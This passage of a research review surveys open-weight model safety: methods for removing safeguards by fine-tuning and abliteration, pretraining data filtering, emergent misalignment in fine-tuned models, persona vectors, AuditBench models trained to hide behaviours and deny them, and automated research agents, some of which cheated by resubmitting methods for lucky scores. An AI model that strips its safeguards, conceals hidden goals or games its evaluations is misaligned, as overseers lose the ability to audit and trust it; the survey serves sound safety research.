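Qi and colleagues argue that such defences could still be useful against accidental damage, or against an attacker with few resources, if their developers stated clearly what they protect against. They compare the defences to safes, which some laboratories certify to withstand an expert with a fixed set of tools for 15 minutes.

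### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed text about biological threats before training began, because a model cannot recover knowledge it never had. They used Llama 3.3 to draw up lists of suspicious terms from a set of biology papers, and flagged any document in their training data that contained at least two of those terms. In the stricter version of the filter, they deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. In the other, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

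They then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on hazardous biology. To make sure that the tests measured knowledge, the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. (On the full set of WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.)

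The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to these threats, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breakers. TAR and RepNoise had also failed this test, and passing it is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the information.

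However, filtered models can still use information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help, which makes this failure less serious for information that is easy to find.

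The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to make the true facts harder to learn. The false information brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues), a March 2026 review, concludes that it can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. For example, a model that can write letters can also write fraudulent ones. It is unclear whether filtering suits cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, was ineffective, so the details of how filtering is done seem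 to matter. Several of the reviewers had worked on the filtered models, which makes their caution more persuasive.

### TamperBench

By early 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of defences and tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test, with the first results published in February. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and direct changes to activations.

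For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, excluding any that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without this rule, the result kept could come from a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. For instance, the most harmful version of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A separate program graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

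Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack (lower is better). Five were versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with published defences. TAR did best among these, and its worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but it had already cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but it was still far too large for the protection gained.

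Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, making another 21 defended versions. None withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. After they tuned its settings, a defence called Booster did much better against much weaker attacks, which used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. It reduced the harmfulness score of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07, but stronger attacks still defeated it. This suggests that some defences could help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but would not stop anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

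A few tests on larger models gave no sign that size helps. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93 after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. *TamperBench* has so far covered only defences that try to preserve refusals, so these results are not evidence against filtering.

### Attacks that need no training

Most of the defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested what happens if the attacker uses abliteration instead. The study applied two safeguards to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the version of TAR that protects refusals and SEAM. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful training points away from the gradient for ordinary ability. As a result, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful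 data also ruins it.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on three test sets, before and after abliteration.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets, which makes sense because abliteration involves no training and so never triggers the self-destruction. TAR held up better, but its results are uncertain because the paper gives its HarmBench figure after abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

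Kuo and colleagues also counted an attack on a request as successful if any of its 96 variants worked, which overstates what a single edited model would do. With one variant, chosen in advance using other requests, SEAM failed on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Ten variants produced most of the full effect on all three. Under the shallow-safety account, forcing the first words of the answer should work, but it had only a modest effect on models of this size.

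The researchers argue that these safeguards suppress compliance but leave the knowledge from pretraining in place, so any other way of restoring compliance will expose it. Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, includes simulated abliteration in the safety training, much as TAR includes simulated fine-tuning. It can be added to the other defences and reduced the success of the attacks by 10% to 20%, which leaves most of the problem unsolved. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves have easier options.

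### Whether raising the cost is enough

Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR as proof that progress on tamper resistance is possible, when some researchers thought the problem intractable. They aimed to stop only attackers with limited computing power, since anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train their own model. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this sufficiently difficult. The dispute is therefore about how difficult defences can make it, and for which attackers.

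*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, is pessimistic. It estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that the filtered models resisted cost only about $200. It also argues that no safeguard can raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, which is falling. Better hardware cuts that cost by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If better algorithms also continue to cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, the cost will fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

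Suppose a developer wants to ensure that removing a safeguard will still cost at least $10,000 in three years. If only hardware improves, removal must cost about $27,000 today, because the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 each year and 1.4³ is about 2.7. With both kinds of progress, it must cost about $740,000 today.

Larger models might be harder to attack, and the essay expresses this as

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

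where C₀ is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for a model with N weights. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, a model of 700 billion would meet the lower target if k were about 1.07 and the higher one if k were about 1.8. Each step of fine-tuning costs roughly in proportion to the model's size, so k would be 1 if large models took the same number of steps. They may well take fewer, because they learn from fewer examples. The essay's author knew of no published measurements of k for any safeguard.

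The $200 figure is what the filtered models withstood in the experiment, and breaking them could take much more. However, fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage did break them, and according to the essay, AI agents will probably take over more of the engineering work that now discourages unskilled attackers.

Even a successful safeguard might deter the wrong people. As the essay notes, a group with the money and laboratory skill to produce a biological weapon would hardly give up over a $10,000 computing bill. Someone who wants help with a scam might, but filtering does not work for such requests, and defences that target a model's willingness to help currently cost very little to remove. More hopefully, the essay suggests using safeguards to delay misuse and so give more time for other protections against biological attacks. That seems the most defensible case for safeguards, though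 filtering is so far the only method with much evidence that it causes any delay.

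## 2025 to 2026: fine-tuning as a way to build test models

The fine-tuning studies of 2023 showed how easily a chat model loses its safety training. Since 2025, researchers have also used fine-tuning to give models particular flaws on purpose, to test whether anyone can explain, detect or repair those flaws. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed with known mutations. Because the researchers know a flaw is there, they can tell when an auditor has missed it, which they can't be sure of with an ordinary model.

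### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model advocated eradicating humanity and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Emergent misalignment goes beyond a loss of refusals, because the questions did not ask for harmful help.

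*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The vulnerabilities alone therefore cannot explain the change. The model may be learning what kind of assistant would hand over unsafe code without a warning.

The best-known figure for the effect, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Among the open-weight models in the original study, the effect was strongest in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

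Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 open-weight models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in score between the insecure and secure versions in two training runs. A higher number means insecure code made the model more misaligned.

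| Model | Billions of weights | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, base model | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no consistent effect. Because the researchers could save copies of the open models during training, they could also see when the misalignment appeared. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. At step 28 of 40, Llama had learned 87% of the task and was still no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Across all the runs that showed the effect, stopping training before misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the model learned of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent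 misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

That conclusion may depend on the data, since insecure code is a weak way to produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got more misalignment than insecure code produced by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

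Edward Turner and colleagues published similar data that others could use on small models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses their 7,049 matched examples of bad and good medical advice. With matched data, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same questions and attribute any difference between the copies to the answers.

### Comparing models and datasets

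Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated

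shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model behaves badly in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 37% afterwards, the shift is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion weights | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 |
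| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Llama was the second most susceptible. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability, so some of its score may reflect worse answers rather than worse intentions. Qwen3.8's result may be near zero because the LoRA fine-tuning did not change the parts that combine information across tokens in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once.

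They found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, because the consistent cases in the earlier study were all models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the later study has 70 billion.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of model. On the eight original questions, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, but their answers on the discrimination tests shifted by 0.18. A researcher using only those eight questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

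Small open models also let researchers vary the training data systematically. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily between tasks. A model trained to give harmful medical advice was therefore more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary. Their main results come from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and experiments on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 supported them.

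Fine-tuning the misaligned models on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations reduced misalignment to near zero. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI likewise used about 200 harmless examples to remove misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. However, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some repaired models passed the standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data.

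### Persona vectors

Why narrow training has such broad effects is still disputed. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or persona, that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. The OpenAI team looked for such a persona by using a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the training data implies, or to the training process itself.

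In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a simpler tool, the persona vector, which needs only a description of a trait. Arditi had earlier led the work on the refusal direction. To find a direction for evil, a researcher asks the model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be harmless. A judge model scores the answers, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. As with the refusal direction, the vector is the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, here taken over all the tokens of the remaining answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic procedure.

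To monitor fine-tuning, a researcher can run the model on the same prompts before and after training and measure how far its average activation has moved along the vector:

drift = v̂ · (h_after − h_before)

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. If v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the drift is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the character changes produced by narrow fine-tuning.

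Drift can also happen during a conversation, without any change to the weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks it in Llama 3.3 with a related direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, the model moved steadily away from that role and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept its activations within a normal range, it suggested seeking contact with other people instead.

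Researchers can use the vectors to limit drift as well as measure it. One method subtracts the vector when the model answers, but this can damage the model's other abilities. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the activations towards the trait, training is less likely to change the weights in that direction.

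Chen and Arditi tested this on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model in a follow-up post, *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught the model 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Without steering, it answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering and only 37% with steering at answer time.

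The best figures for Llama come from Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, and compared training without steering to training with the strongest steering they tried.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Sycophancy data | Hallucination data |
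|---|---|---|
| Trait score with strongest steering | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Successful harmful prompts, no steering | 8.2% | 61.0% |
| Successful harmful prompts, strongest steering | 11.9% | 22.0% |

Without steering, the trait scores of the study's three models were between 89% and 100%, so steering suppressed most of Llama's sycophancy but hardly any of its hallucination. Llama's MMLU scores stayed between 58.0% and 62.9%. Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the refusals and that steering partly prevented this. Steering against sycophancy made results slightly worse on one safety test and slightly better on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

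Extracting a persona vector also depends on the model acting out the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract a vector for evil from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers. A vector from a fine-tuned version worked on the original, so the direction was apparently there even though the standard method could not find it. This fits Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that vectors extracted from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining could still steer the finished chat model.

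### AuditBench

Researchers name a trait before they steer or monitor it, but an auditor usually has to find out what is wrong. In one earlier exercise, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. However, people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test, and results from a single model are weak evidence about auditing in general.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by releasing 56 fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, along with an AI agent to audit them. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers also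 trained versions of Qwen.

The researchers trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either using only examples of answers that concealed the behaviour or by also penalising confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with the two methods at each stage produced 56 models.

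The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
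| Generating the user's messages, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools made the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, and did not read activations. For example, when asked to invent user messages, one version wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to discover that the model treated such users differently.

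White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on model versions trained with documents and the weaker training against confession. In one of these versions, which was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but two of the tools that used a second AI model found it in 15 runs. On versions with the stronger training, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

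This is partly because the agent used its tools poorly. It never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. It also followed false leads, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to flaws they did not have. A more capable agent might benefit more from the same information. Even so, the results give little evidence that access to activations alone makes a hidden flaw easy to find.

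### Automated researchers

AI agents have also begun to look for repairs. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce in small open-weight models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The researchers measured these failures in chat models as released, rather than planting them.

The agents worked with five models. They used the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to test for power-seeking and for claims that a source does not support. They used a Qwen model for sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. They used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks and privacy, Gemma 2 for deception, and Olmo 3 for social bias and concealed uncertainty. All five had between about 2 and 7 billion weights, small enough for an agent to train and test quickly.

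Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the results. They could not use answers from a stronger model as training data. On each of three to five benchmarks, a separate program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

improvement = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

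The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these numbers, which is low if any of them is low. A method that achieves 0.4 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and a method that achieves 0 on either scores 0. The program rejected methods that significantly reduced mathematical ability, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the score on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined further safety training with edits to the refusal direction.

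The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

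They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. The larger limitation is that all ten failures already had good benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on research tasks without a reliable check, agents may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

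### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Most test models get their flaw from a few thousand training examples on one theme, whereas a commercial model's behavior comes from many kinds of training. An audit method might therefore work on test models only because their flaws are unusually easy to detect.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, some of them Llama models, with the originals by running both on 10,000 web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations across the texts. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, this average difference revealed what the model had been fine-tuned on. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, decoding the difference gave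 words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding it to the model's activations made the model produce text much like its fine-tuning data.

An AI agent with this information identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces, so a method that relies on these traces would probably miss flaws that arise in broader training.

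The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by becoming slightly more likely to write about cakes in any context. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference between the two models and replaced it with its value in the original model. Performance on the training data got worse, while performance on unrelated text improved in the Llama and Qwen models.

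This also suggests mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, one part unrelated text to ten parts training data was enough to remove most of the traces, but the model also learned the planted false facts less well. Mixing can therefore make test models more realistic, but it sometimes weakens the planted flaw.

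*AuditBench* partly follows this approach, since half the conversations used to plant a behaviour were ordinary. White-box tools barely improved auditing of the models trained this way, so these models are at least not easy targets for the tools tested. However, none of those tools directly compared a model with the original Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still be easier to audit than models with more diffuse flaws. They respond mainly by varying the training, because nobody knows which kind of test model best resembles a future system with a real flaw.

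Evidence on whether more natural training causes emergent misalignment is mixed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they trained a model that exploited flawed tests in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite later work that found emergent misalignment after reward hacking in a company's production training. Emergent misalignment therefore also occurs outside artificial datasets, but the rates measured on those datasets are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary training.

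## 2025 to 2026: Meta's change of policy and fine-tuning tests before release

The newest Llama model in these experiments is Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. Meta published the weights of one more generation, Llama 4, in April 2025, then kept its next model closed and returned to open weights only in August 2026. In between, OpenAI released open-weight models after fine-tuning one of them for harmful abilities to find out how dangerous it could become. Lermen and colleagues had asked developers to assess this risk in 2023.

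### Llama 4

Llama 4 got a poor reception. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had raised some of the published benchmark scores by using versions of the model fine-tuned for particular tasks. It never released those versions, and the downloadable model performed worse. Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained the model on test questions. A later article in Fortune (2026) quotes a Meta executive, who has since left, calling this "simply not true".

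The admission matters to researchers who experiment on open weights because they need the original model's scores to tell whether an edit has damaged it, and the developer's published scores may belong to a different model. Llama 4 was also too large for many laboratories. Its smaller version had 109 billion weights, while Llama 3 had started at 8 billion.

*Life After Llama* recounts how Meta reorganised its AI work after the criticism. A new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took over development of its main models, and Alexandr Wang became the company's AI chief.

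### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that people who download the weights could make the model more harmful, and that a rigorous assessment should therefore cover the ways they could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards before release once a model reaches High capability.

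In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. For cybersecurity, they had the model write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

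The 2023 experiments on Llama 2-Chat only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI tried to add skill as well. Letting the model browse also makes the test more realistic, because O'Brien and colleagues found that even a model without hazardous knowledge can use a passage that someone supplies.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model was below High too, noting that the fine-tuning had used training tools the company considers field-leading. gpt-oss might marginally advance what open models could do in biology, but on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release.

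How reassuring this is depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, because a better attempt might have succeeded. The "worst case" in the paper's title is the worst that one team had produced by August 2025. Few attackers could have matched OpenAI's resources then, so the result seems fairly good evidence about the short term. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights stay public while training methods and data improve. OpenAI sensibly kept the fine-tuned versions private, so outsiders who want to check the result have to repeat the fine-tuning themselves.

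Comparing a new model only with existing open models could also let hazardous skill build up over many releases. If developers treated a gain of three points on some test of that skill as too small to matter, ten releases in a row could each pass, and the best open model would end up 30 points higher. The High threshold protects against this because it does not move when competitors publish stronger models.

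The study also covers only abilities that could contribute to severe harm. It does not address how much it would cost to get gpt-oss to write scams or hate speech, though the earlier experiments on other open-weight models suggest very little.

### Whether the Llama studies had an influence

OpenAI did what Lermen and colleagues had recommended, using a more demanding test than their own experiment. The Llama studies plausibly contributed to this, but their influence is not documented. OpenAI knew about this line of research, because Qi and colleagues had told the company in 2023 that they had fine-tuned away GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But the reasoning in the model card is simple enough that anyone preparing to publish weights could have reached it independently.

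The fine-tuning research had a clearer influence on public debate. In November 2024, the Transformer article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* cited the $200 cost of removing Llama 2's safety training as evidence that Meta could not control how people used its models.

### Muse Spark stays closed

On April 8, 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new division. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first model without open weights. Users could access it through Meta's website and app, and a few selected developers had access through an API. Fortune reported that Meta hoped to open later versions.

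In October, when Meta was keeping a newer model closed, Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He gave this explanation six months after the launch of Muse Spark. It may be incomplete, since a company that has fallen behind its competitors also has commercial reasons to keep a good model closed.

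The security concern has some support in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Before applying safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats, meaning it could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to one of the threats in its safety framework. Meta rated the remaining risk with safeguards as "moderate or lower" and launched the model inside its own products. The system with safeguards refused 98.0% of requests on a test of biological misuse and 99.4% on a test about chemical agents.

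The safeguards that reduced the risk included refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the refusals to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Little of this would protect a downloaded copy, because monitoring happens on Meta's servers and safety training, though it comes with the weights, is easy to remove.

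Filtering is the exception because its effects can survive a lot of fine-tuning. But Muse Spark still answered 88.4% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly, compared with 70.5% for the unmodified 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Whatever Meta filtered out, the model still had much of the knowledge this test measures.

Meta also tested the model on obstacles that would otherwise deter real attackers or limit their success, and compared it with three unnamed open models.

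| Obstacles related to | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, lower on chemical threats and the same on the third test. By OpenAI's reasoning about other open models, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have added little biological risk and perhaps more chemical risk. The same scores are also a reason to worry about the models people can already download.

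Meta rated the original Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower", partly because the model was well behind its competitors at carrying out attacks. When Meta updated the model to version 1.1 in July, it could no longer rule out that the model would pose a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards, too.

### Muse Glimmer

On August 10, 2026, Meta announced that it would focus on open-weight models. It promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg also published an essay of more than 6,000 words on how the company thought AI should develop.

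Muse Glimmer came out the same day. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model with 30 billion weights that Meta distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate the larger model. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that is much more permissive than the Llama licences. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

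Glimmer is a convenient size for safety researchers because its 16-bit weights take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on one large GPU. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists these full-precision weights specifically for fine-tuning and research. It lists no base model, however, so researchers cannot make the before-and-after comparisons that the Llama 2 pairs allowed. The model also always reasons before it answers, so methods that look for refusal in the activations just before the first word of a reply may need some adjustment.

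Meta trained Glimmer on examples of safe behaviour and then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations of its policies. Some of this training covered risks that a chat model like Llama 2-Chat did not face, such as hostile instructions hidden in tool output.

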